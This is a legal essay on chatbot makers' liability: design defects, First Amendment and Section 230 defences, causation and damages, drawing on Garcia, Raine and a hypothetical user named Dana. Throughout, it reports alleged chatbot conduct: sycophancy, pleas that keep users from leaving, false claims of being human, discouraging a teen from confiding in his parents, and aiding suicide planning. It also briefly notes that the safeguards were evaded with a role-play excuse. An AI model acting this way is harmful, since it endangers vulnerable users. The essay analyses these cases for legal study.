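Flattery comes mostly from training, so the dispute is about whether training a model to please people is a design choice. Plaintiffs already say it is. One complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "designed GPT-4o to never say no". In *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (2026), Browning, a retired Texas judge, argues that developers have a motive to build companions that ask probing questions and prolong the chat, because they want conversational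 data to improve their models.

There is a good case for calling this design. The company decides what the training should reward, tests the result and chooses which version to release. It can also withdraw a version, as OpenAI did in April 2025, when it pulled an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. A company that can measure a tendency and reverse it is in much the same position as a carmaker whose cars pull to the left. It doesn't matter that no employee wrote the particular compliment Dana received, any more than it matters that the carmaker's employees don't drive the cars.

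The companies can reasonably reply that nobody chose these words, which the model produced in response to what the user typed. Flattery also works through its meaning, as it does in a letter or a novel, and courts don't treat a novelist's ingratiating style as a manufacturing problem. The training that makes a model agreeable also makes it helpful, so a safer version might be worse at everything else. And if too much agreeableness is a defect, a jury would have to decide how much is too much, with little evidence about when it becomes dangerous.

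The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument on whether training is design. That doesn't settle whether the harm came from the design or from an idea. One test is whether the harm would have been similar if the conversation had been about something else. Dana's chatbot could have talked about choir, chemistry or her old school, and if it had agreed with her and asked another question every time, she would probably have suffered much the same harm. The harm would come from a pattern that runs through the conversations, whatever their subject. In Mathias Habib's case, by contrast, little of his family's account would remain without the idea that life is suffering.

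If courts accepted this distinction, claims about dependence would fit the defect theory better than some claims about deaths do, although courts take the injuries involved less seriously. Some cases would still be hard to classify. One character asked Garcia's son to stay faithful to her and not to entertain other women's interest. That is a particular message, but it may also be part of a general pattern of possessive messages. Garcia told the Senate committee that the companies could have designed their chatbots differently, but a plaintiff would need many users' transcripts, or the company's own tests, to prove that the pattern was general.

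A chatbot's claims to be human are easier to treat as a defect than its warmth. Browning describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems after a stroke, who fell on his way to meet a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". The chatbot had repeatedly assured him that it was real and had given him an address. Those assurances were words too, but a company can train and test a chatbot not to give them, and an honest user loses very little. Removing warmth would take away more, because many lonely people use companions for it. A jury weighing risk against benefit would have to count those people's relief in the company's favor.

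### Investors, model suppliers and app stores

Character.AI's bankruptcy, reported in Dupré's (2026) *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, gives injured users a strong reason to look for other defendants.

Shareholders usually can't lose more than they put into a company, which is partly why people form companies. To argue that the founders were legally the same as the company, Garcia also had to allege that they had used it for an improper purpose and that this had injured her. Conway thought Garcia's allegations could conceivably support that theory and gave her 90 days to gather evidence on whether the Florida court had power over the founders. Conway did not find the founders liable.

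Google was more exposed because Garcia alleged that it had supplied more than money. A component maker is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it substantially participates in building it into the product and that integration creates the defect. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that Google provided computing services without which the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway found these allegations sufficient at that stage, though simply publishing research that Character.AI copied would not have been enough. Google denied that any of its proprietary technology was in the app.

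She also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. According to the complaint, Google employees had studied the dangers of an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, and Google had refused to release it because of its safety policies. That caution became evidence of what Google knew. Companies could unfortunately conclude that it is safer not to study such risks, though a supplier that does not study them may still be negligent.

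These rules leave an ordinary model supplier's liability largely unclear. Many companion apps run on a model that another company rents out to thousands of customers. If the app's maker adds a clingy persona, the supplier can argue that it sold a general-purpose component and had no part in the integration. If the model already tended to flatter users and discourage them from leaving, the plaintiff can argue that the component itself was defective. The supplier's defense is weaker if its engineers helped tune the companion.

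Claims against app stores are the most speculative. Character.AI was available through Apple and Google, with a rating of 12 and over until mid-2024. Strict liability can extend to sellers who did not design the product, and a California appeals court applied it to Amazon in 2020 over a laptop battery that exploded. The court called Amazon an "integral part" of the enterprise that produced and marketed the goods. Like Amazon, an app store stands between maker and customer and often takes a share of the payment. But Ayanian points out that Amazon's liability depended on its role in distributing tangible goods. A plaintiff would have to persuade a court that the chatbot is a product and that offering a download is enough like delivering a battery. The store would also have a better Section 230 argument than the chatbot's maker, because someone else made the app.

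## Do free speech law and Section 230 protect chatbot makers?

Section 230 probably doesn't protect a company from claims over text that its own model generated. The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to these claims, because many lawyers think chatbot output is speech. A court that agreed could dismiss much of a case like Dana's even if the chatbot's design was defective. No appeals court has decided either question for a chatbot.

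The two defences are also hard to reconcile, because Section 230 covers other people's words, while the First Amendment argument is partly that the chatbot's words are the company's own. Defendants can plead inconsistent defences, but a judge will notice if a company claims authorship for one defence and denies it for the other.

### What the *Garcia* court held about speech

The First Amendment restricts the government, but courts apply it to private lawsuits too, because a court's award of damages is a government action. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in *Snyder v. Phelps* that a soldier's father couldn't collect damages from church members who had picketed near his son's funeral.

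Character Technologies asked Judge Conway to dismiss all of Megan Garcia's claims on free speech grounds. Its lawyers cited earlier suits that blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song and *Dungeons & Dragons* for suicides, and wrote that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News. The company relied mainly on its users' right to receive speech rather than its own right to speak. Eric Goldman's blog suggests that this let the company avoid saying who had written the chatbot's words, but meant giving up some of its best arguments. The company also had to defend a listener's right to receive messages to which he was allegedly addicted.

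Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. Defendants ordinarily can't assert other people's rights, but she compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. The company then had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. Its lawyers had compared the chatbots to video-game characters and to people on social media, but Conway thought they hadn't explained how the chatbots were similar, or "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." She was therefore "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output is speech.

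This is narrower than a ruling that chatbot output isn't speech. The company could have raised the argument again after discovery, with evidence about how the model produces its replies, but the case settled first. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) had argued that the question needed an earlier answer because AI is a pervasive tool for communication and research, but Conway didn't allow the immediate appeal.

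Other courts now face the same question. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband, and she has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Judges tend to postpone such questions if they can. In July 2026, for example, the judge in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over statements by Google's AI left several novel issues undecided (Claims Journal, 2026).

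### The case for treating chatbot output as speech

The law professor Clay Calvert, in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), thinks the Supreme Court has all but settled whether chatbot output is speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It reasoned that games communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters and dialogue. Companion chatbots use these devices too. California had argued that games were different because the player helps determine what happens. The Court replied that young readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been doing the same for decades.

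A second precedent, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerns the company's own expression. The Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that an AI company makes similar editorial choices when it picks training data, sets the model's objectives and builds its guardrails. This argument is weaker for any particular reply, because a newspaper editor has usually read the article, while nobody at the company has read what the chatbot told Dana. The argument could also hurt the company in a product liability case, because if the training expresses the company's choices, the company will struggle to argue that the chatbot's flattery was an accident.

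An argument based on the user's right to receive information doesn't require identifying a speaker. Barthold cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipient's rights, so it didn't need to decide whether a Chinese publisher had free speech rights. By the same reasoning, Dana might have a right to read a chatbot's replies even if no one with free speech rights composed them.

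Defenders of protection worry most about government censorship. The digital rights group EFF points out that without protection, the state might ban chatbots that criticise the administration. A rule that helped Garcia could also let officials decide what hundreds of millions of people read about politics. Judges will probably find this argument more persuasive than any analogy to video games.

### The case against

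The first argument against protection is that chatbot output has no human speaker. A technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, TLPC, told Conway that a language model generates text statistically and has no expressive purpose. It added that copyright law already excludes work without a human author. The copyright comparison is weak, because copyright rewards authors while the First Amendment also protects readers. For example, people have a right to read a statute even though nobody owns its copyright.

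Conway found more support in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Calvert replies that Barrett was writing about platforms that sort other people's posts, and that the central issue in *Garcia* was users' rights, which don't depend on anyone's editorial choice. Calvert's criticism of the order seems right, but Barrett's question still matters when a company claims its chatbot's output as its own expression.

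Plaintiffs can also concede that the output is speech but argue that the law may still punish its use. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports this as the fallback position of Garcia's lawyers. A case about a human speaker gives them some support. Michelle Carter, a Massachusetts teenager, sent her boyfriend messages urging him to kill himself and told him by phone to get back into a truck filling with carbon monoxide. He died. Carter's words were speech, but they were also the means by which she caused his death, and in 2019 the state's highest court upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter despite her First Amendment defence.

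*Snyder* may help plaintiffs too, even though the father lost. The Court stressed that the picketers were addressing public issues, and said that speech on purely private matters gets less protection. Dana's conversations about choir and bedtime are purely private. A companion's reply also depends on what one user has confided to it, whereas a song or a video game reaches everyone in much the same form.

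Calvert (2026) predicts in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that First Amendment protection would defeat most injury claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could prove incitement. Incitement requires words directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it, and hardly any companion chats would qualify. This prediction is probably too pessimistic about plaintiffs' chances. The Carter case suggests another exception, though a narrow one, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so a state could still sue over the claim that Dana's app was safe for teenagers.

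A claim that Dana's chatbot was too engaging is easier to defeat. Goldman cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users. Calling Roblox "addictive" seemed to the court like another way of saying that its interactive features worked. But the court overlooked the difference between enjoying something and being unable to stop.

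### Can a rule against fostering dependence be neutral?

Much depends on whether a rule is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. Courts usually subject such rules to strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The government rarely succeeds. Courts apply a less demanding test to content-neutral rules, such as limits on noise at night.

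A general ban on making users dependent may not count as content-neutral, even if it doesn't mention any topic or opinion, because the dependence may arise from how users react to what they read. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court held that listeners' reaction to speech isn't a content-neutral basis for regulating it. If a user comes back every night because the chatbot says it understands her, a company will argue that the ban punishes the chatbot's message for its effect on her.

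The state's best answer is that Dana's dependence came from a pattern that appeared in conversations on every subject, so a rule aimed at the pattern needn't favor any idea. Such a rule can be neutral even if someone has to read the conversation to apply it. In 2022, the Supreme Court treated a Texas city's billboard rules as neutral even though an inspector had to read a sign to know which rule covered it.

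How legislators write the rule therefore matters a great deal. Compare three rules that might have helped Dana:

- The app must pause for ten minutes after an hour of continuous use.
- The app must end the session when a user says goodbye.
- The chatbot must not tell a departing user that it will miss her.

The first rule is the easiest to defend as neutral, because a company can obey it without changing a word of any reply. The second is nearly as easy to defend, because it guarantees the user a way out and applies to every reply that would have followed. The third forbids a particular message and would probably face strict scrutiny. But the second would stop the same plea as the third, which suggests that legislators can avoid some constitutional trouble without giving up much protection.

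Courts can block neutral rules too. In 2026, a federal judge blocked a Virginia law that by default limited under-16s to an hour a day on social media. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that California's law has done better, partly because another judge called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' interests. A flattering chatbot also gives users what a model predicts they will like, but the comparison is limited because a feed's ranking system doesn't compose sentences.

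Neutrality is harder to maintain in an injury suit than in a statute. Negligence law applies to everyone, but Dana's jury would see her transcripts and might blame the company for particular things the chatbot said. A jury instruction to ignore the words, like the one in the K.G.M. trial, would reduce the constitutional risk but weaken her case.

### Required notices and forbidden replies

Laws that make a company say something raise their own First Amendment problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three standards that courts might use:

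- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when the government dictates what someone must say.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from the *Central Hudson* case, applies to commercial speech. The rule must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- **Zauderer review**, also named after a case, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

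A notice that the user is talking to an AI should satisfy the last of these standards, because it is true and nobody seriously disputes it. But companies can contest which standard applies. When xAI challenged a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, the judge chose intermediate scrutiny although the disclosures seemed factual. In March 2026 he refused to block the law but thought xAI might eventually win, and the company appealed.

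Requiring a warning that companion chatbots can cause dependence would be much riskier legally. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have struck down compelled cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. A company could point to similar disagreement about chatbots. *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked Colorado's required notices to minors about the health effects of social media. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) describes a First Amendment suit filed in October 2026 against California's social media warning law.

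California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, also requires periodic reminders for minors to take a break, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). These reminders are advice rather than fact, so they fit the lenient standard less well than the AI notice does. But the advice is mild, and the company doesn't have to call its own product harmful.

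Bans on particular replies face the hardest test. The law firm Baker Botts describes a New York bill, S9051, that would stop chatbots from using personal pronouns with minors, expressing personal opinions, simulating emotional relationships or putting flattery ahead of safety. Read literally, the pronoun ban would prohibit "I think you forgot to balance the oxygen". A court could easily find the ban broader than necessary to protect Dana. A narrower ban on telling a child that the chatbot is human would be easier to justify, because the statement is false.

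As proposed, Tennessee's SB 1493 would make it a felony to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or simulate human emotional relationships. Training is conduct, which the state can generally regulate more freely than speech. But the bill defines the forbidden training by the model's later output, so a court may still treat it as a regulation of content.

These laws mostly protect minors, which gives the states only a limited legal advantage. In *Brown*, the Court said governments have no general power to control the ideas children encounter. It also rejected California's studies of violent games because they showed at best correlation, not causation. The evidence on companion chatbots currently has much the same weakness. Barthold concludes that bans on companions for minors would fail strict scrutiny.

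The America First Policy Institute, which favors regulation, answers that if the government can restrict a product or service offline, it can restrict the digital version. It relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in June 2025. That decision undercuts Goldman's earlier claim that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. But *Paxton* concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, so it should do more to support state limits on a chatbot's sexual conversations with minors than limits on its friendliness.

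Courts have had little chance to test limits on AI output. xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on technology that generates fake nude images, but the judge refused a preliminary injunction mainly because the company had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed in September 2026.

### Who provides a generated reply?

Section 230 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that helps create a text therefore can't use Section 230 to escape liability for it.

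Dana's messages prompted the chatbot's question at bedtime, but neither she nor any other user wrote it, so the company seems to be its author. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, reached the same conclusion in 2023. Reason quotes him as saying that when ChatGPT creates content later challenged as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense".

Companies can argue that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail if the harmful statement never existed before the chatbot produced it. The chatbot's question to Dana about her old school, for example, was presumably not in its training data.

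Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that Section 230 covers generative AI. It draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive and indifferent to what it recommended. But the Court did not apply Section 230 in that case, and users had written the posts. A chatbot's maker would have to show that a system that writes its own sentences is equally passive.

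A more inventive argument is that the chatbot itself is the other "content provider". Reason notes law professor Eugene Volokh's objection, made about defamation, that immunity for the company would leave the injured person with nobody to sue. Congress also defined a content provider as a "person or entity", and software is probably neither.

On Character.AI, users can write a character's name, description and opening greeting. If the app displays a greeting exactly as another user wrote it, the company has a good Section 230 defence to a claim about those words. The defence is much weaker for the character's later replies, because the model generates them. A plaintiff would therefore do better to base a claim on how the model behaves across many characters than on one character's written description.

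The nearest precedents involve advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs sued over scam advertisements that Meta's AI tools helped produce. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, the court thought Meta could plausibly be the creator of text or images that its algorithm had selected with only "inspiration from the scammers". A persona written by a Character.AI user is arguably the same kind of inspiration, since the user supplies the idea of a jealous girlfriend and the model generates what she says when Dana tries to leave. But the court was deciding a motion to dismiss, and the case concerned an advertising tool rather than a companion chatbot.

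No court order appears to reject Section 230 as a defence for chatbots, though some press reports say courts have already done so. Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had ruled on whether the law covers AI-generated content. Quinn Emanuel found in April 2026 that courts had ruled in the early generative AI cases, including *Garcia*, without discussing Section 230. In July, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described growing reluctance to apply the defence to AI tools, but the decisions it names are *Bouck* and another case against Meta.

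Even a company with a good Section 230 defence may now have to wait longer to benefit from it. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's early appeals in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), treating Section 230 as a defence to liability and not as immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objects that the law's main value was ending bad cases early. The ruling makes it more likely that families suing OpenAI or Google in the federal courts of the western states will reach discovery before an appeals court considers the defence.

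Congress could settle the Section 230 question by amending the statute. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude claims over generative AI from its protection, but the bill did not pass. If Cox is right, such a law would mainly spare plaintiffs from having to argue that Section 230 doesn't apply.

More recent bills regulate the chatbots themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee has approved the GUARD Act, which would limit access and impose design and disclosure requirements, according to The Blaze's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech*. RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026) criticises both that bill and the newer CHATBOT Act as restrictions on protected expression. Congress can rewrite Section 230 by majority vote but not the First Amendment, so any such law would probably face the same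 dispute over whether chatbot output is speech.

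## How can a court decide whether the chatbot caused the harm?

Even if a court rejects the free speech defence and finds a chatbot's design defective, the plaintiff must still prove that the defect caused the harm. Lawyers divide this into general causation, whether chatbots can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, whether this chatbot harmed this person. No jury has answered either question about a chatbot. The social media cases suggest that, at least in California, a plaintiff with a serious injury and a careful expert can get both questions to a jury. Dana's bigger problem may be that the law often doesn't treat what happened to her as an injury.

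### But-for cause, substantial factor and foreseeability

Under the basic test, called but-for cause, a court decides whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The answer depends on what that conduct was. If Dana's lawyers say that the chatbot's pleas to stay were defective, they must compare what happened to her with what would have happened if the same chatbot had not made those pleas. The company could admit that Dana would have slept better without the app and still win by showing that she would have stayed up just as late without the pleas.

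The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. If two fires meet and burn down a house, neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. Partly for this reason, many courts ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Ayanian cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), in which California's Supreme Court adopted the substantial-factor test for negligence. California's standard jury instruction says that a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but needn't be the only cause. Ordinarily, conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. So Dana's change of schools doesn't defeat her claim unless it would have isolated her just as badly by itself.

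Judge Kuhl applied this test in November 2025, when she refused to end K.G.M.'s case before trial. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll and autoplay harmed her, and an expert was prepared to testify that such features can cause that type of harm (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). Kuhl agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex", but thought a jury should resolve them.

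Meta also argued that no warning would have helped, since K.G.M. never read Instagram's terms of service. But her expert had proposed large, prominent warnings, and her mother testified that she would never have given K.G.M. a phone if she had known of the harms. This evidence was enough to send the failure-to-warn claim to the jury, though jurors may discount what a parent says with hindsight.

The general kind of harm must also be foreseeable, though the exact sequence of events need not be. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker when users tell the chatbot that they want to die.

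### Can chatbots cause this kind of harm?

A judge first decides whether the jury may hear the plaintiff's experts. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) sets out California's approach. The judge checks whether the material and reasoning an expert relies on can support the expert's opinion, but does not decide whether the opinion is right.

Kuhl relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a son blamed his father's lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work. The trial judge had excluded the son's experts because no study linked exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard shouldn't lose just because scientists haven't finished studying it. The social media companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), in which the court excluded an expert who had concluded from a single clinical trial that a diabetes drug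 could cause heart failure. The researchers who ran the trial had warned that the finding might be a false positive, and the expert hadn't considered other human studies that found no link.

Kuhl let ten of the eleven experts testify but barred them from discussing the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025).

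A court could admit or exclude an expert on chatbots. Under *Garner*, a thin literature is not disqualifying, so an expert who drew together the experiments on pleas, the year-long surveys and the donated transcripts would have a reasonable chance of being heard. One who cited only the loneliness of heavy users, and ignored the four-week trial in which no assigned version had a significant effect, would look more like the expert excluded in *Onglyza*. The families suing Google may find it harder to get their experts heard because their suits are in federal court, where the rules have since 2023 explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that the opinion is probably reliable.

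### From a population to one person

Epidemiologists study groups, so their results don't show directly what happened to one member of a group. Courts sometimes bridge the gap with the relative risk, or RR, which is how many times as often exposed people suffer the harm as unexposed people. The share of exposed cases that are due to the exposure is

(RR − 1) / RR

Suppose, using invented figures, that each year 20 in every 10,000 teenagers without a companion chatbot go to hospital after harming themselves, compared with 30 in every 10,000 who use one. The relative risk (RR) is 30 divided by 20, or 1.5. Twenty of the 30 users would have gone to hospital anyway, so the chatbot accounts for the other 10, or 33%. If 60 in every 10,000 users went to hospital, the RR would be 3 and the chatbot would account for 40 of the 60, or 67%.

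Some courts look for a relative risk (RR) above 2 because the share of cases among exposed people that is attributable to the exposure passes 50%, and so meets the civil standard of proof, only above that level. *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (Tortini, 2014), a defence lawyer's blog post, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein contrasting courts with government agencies, which may regulate a substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship". *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) stresses that the threshold is a legal adaptation and that epidemiologists don't use one.

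The threshold can produce crude results. If the RR is 1.5 and there is no other evidence, all 30 families lose, although the chatbot injured 10 of their children. If the RR is 3, all 60 families can win, including 20 whose children would have been hurt anyway.

The formula also depends on assumptions that can easily fail for chatbots, most importantly that the link is causal. Green and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which drinkers get emphysema twice as often as non-drinkers (6.9% against 3.4%). When the researchers look at smokers and non-smokers separately, the difference almost disappears, because the drinkers smoked more. Loneliness could similarly explain a link between chatbot use and self-harm, since lonely teenagers may both use chatbots more and harm themselves more.

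The plaintiff also has to resemble the average exposed person. The relative risk could be 1.5 across all users but much higher among those who chat past midnight, and Dana's lawyers would want the figure for that group.

Studies can also miss the harm when a chatbot makes a breakdown happen earlier. If a chatbot brings on a breakdown at 15 that would otherwise have happened at 19, a study that counts breakdowns by age 20 will show no excess. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) answers that researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after exposure begins. This is a fair answer if someone has collected the data for those periods.

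Finally, the formula assumes the exposure protects nobody. This may well be untrue of chatbots, since some users credit them with preventing a suicide. Suppose the chatbot keeps 10 of the original 20 teenagers out of hospital but puts 20 others there. The total is again 30 and the RR is still 1.5, but the chatbot caused 20 of the 30 cases, or 67%, rather than 33%.

For now, this arithmetic is mostly hypothetical. The year-long surveys of chatbot users measured loneliness and well-being, so they provide no relative risk for self-harm or any other injury. Plaintiffs also usually allege that a particular feature of the chatbot is defective, and comparing users with non-users doesn't isolate the effect of a single feature.

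But most courts don't insist on epidemiology. Green and colleagues cite *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi* (1999), in which a worker blamed talc for his sinus trouble. There were no population studies, but his symptoms eased when he stayed away from work and returned when he went back, and his doctor had considered other causes. Dana's family could offer similar evidence if her sleep recovered during two weeks without the app and worsened when she got it back. The company would ask whether those two weeks fell in the school holidays, which could also explain the change.

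### When the harm is suicide

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The Supreme Court held that the railway wasn't liable for his death.

Courts have since made several exceptions. A defendant can be liable if its negligence caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse to commit suicide. Hospitals and jails can be liable because they are in charge of people they know are at risk. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court extended liability to defendants who meant to cause serious distress, if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Many courts now ask whether suicide was one of the risks that made the conduct careless. This test suits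 the chatbot plaintiffs best, because a company that trains its model to respond to suicidal users has recognised the risk.

OpenAI's lawyers have a useful California precedent in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Pastors had counselled a young man who later killed himself, and the state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who aren't therapists have no general duty to prevent a suicide. Like those pastors, a chatbot listens and gives advice without having custody of anyone. But the parents in *Nally* complained mainly that the pastors hadn't done enough, while Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT actively helped their son plan his death. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, their lawyer, Jay Edelson, says OpenAI twice changed the model's rules to require it to discuss self-harm. If that is true, *Nally* is a poor comparison.

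### Vulnerable users

A defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if a less vulnerable person would have been hurt less. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), a boy lightly kicked a classmate on the shin, not knowing that the leg was already injured. The classmate lost the use of the leg, and the boy was liable for the full injury. The same rule applies to psychological vulnerability. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a 14-year-old girl was physically unhurt in a car crash but soon developed schizophrenia. A federal appeals court held that the defendants could be liable if the crash had triggered the illness, even if she was predisposed to it. But the court added that the jury could award less if she would probably have become ill eventually anyway.

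People who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis would rely on this reasoning. But the rule only concerns how much harm the defendant pays for. The plaintiff must first show that the company was careless or its product defective, which usually depends on what the company could foresee about ordinary users or about this particular user.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some will be ill or in crisis, even if it can't tell which ones. It can foresee more once a user reveals the problem. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a 2026 suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT worsened the delusions he shared with it. Adam's parents say OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that count is right, OpenAI would have difficulty claiming that his vulnerability was hidden, though it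 could argue that software scores aren't the same as a person's knowledge. Dana never mentioned self-harm, but her questions about school revealed her age, and she told the chatbot her bedtime.

### OpenAI's defences in *Raine*

OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit contains most of the arguments a chatbot maker is likely to use. Its main argument is that Adam was already ill. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company says he told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. This is a serious argument about but-for cause, but the parents can reply that many people live with such thoughts for years, so the earlier illness doesn't explain why Adam died when he did, after months of conversation with ChatGPT.

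In cases about psychosis, the company could argue that heavy use was a symptom of the illness. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist interviewed by Frances and colleagues, compares this to the long debate over cannabis and psychosis. Simpson expects experts to have little trouble diagnosing plaintiffs but more trouble establishing what caused the illness.

OpenAI also points to the people around Adam. He told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his repeated attempts to reach out. A court may well admit such evidence. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles judge let jurors hear sensitive evidence of other causes. The Raines allege, however, that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from telling his parents how he felt. If so, ChatGPT partly caused his isolation, and OpenAI can't treat it as a wholly separate cause.

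OpenAI also relies on its terms of use. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* quotes the company's reference to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use". In product law, misuse is usually a good defence only if the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and a teenager ignoring the terms of use is very easy to foresee. Edelson complains that OpenAI blames Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI has a better argument in the fact that Adam got around the safeguards, which suggests that he knew what he was doing. But his parents say he needed only an innocent excuse, such as that he was "building a character", and a jury might conclude that a safeguard this easy to defeat was itself the defect.

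OpenAI's terms say that people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". Such clauses give a company little protection against a claim that a defective product injured someone, and minors can generally cancel their contracts.

Arbitration clauses are a greater threat to these suits. They send a dispute to a private decision-maker, usually confidentially and with very little right of appeal, so the ruling sets no precedent. The mother of the autistic boy in the Texas suit told the Senate in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration, citing terms her son had accepted at 15 that capped the company's liability at $100. A family can argue that the child has cancelled the contract or that the parents never signed it. Adults who accepted the terms have fewer grounds for avoiding arbitration. A state attorney general isn't a party to the contract, so the clause doesn't bind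 the state.

### Dividing the damages

Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists comparative fault among OpenAI's defences. Under this doctrine, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame and the court reduces the award accordingly. The K.G.M. jury divided responsibility only between two companies, but a jury can also assign shares to the user and the parents.

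Suppose Dana had harmed herself and needed hospital treatment. Her total loss is $1.2 million, but the jury finds that $200,000 of it would have happened anyway because of an earlier depression. The court subtracts that amount before dividing fault, because being ill isn't a fault. The remaining $1 million is $400,000 for treatment and schooling and $600,000 for suffering. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to her father for not supervising her, and 10% to Dana.

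| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and schooling ($400,000) | $360,000 | $240,000 |
| Suffering ($600,000) | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Company pays | $720,000 | $600,000 |

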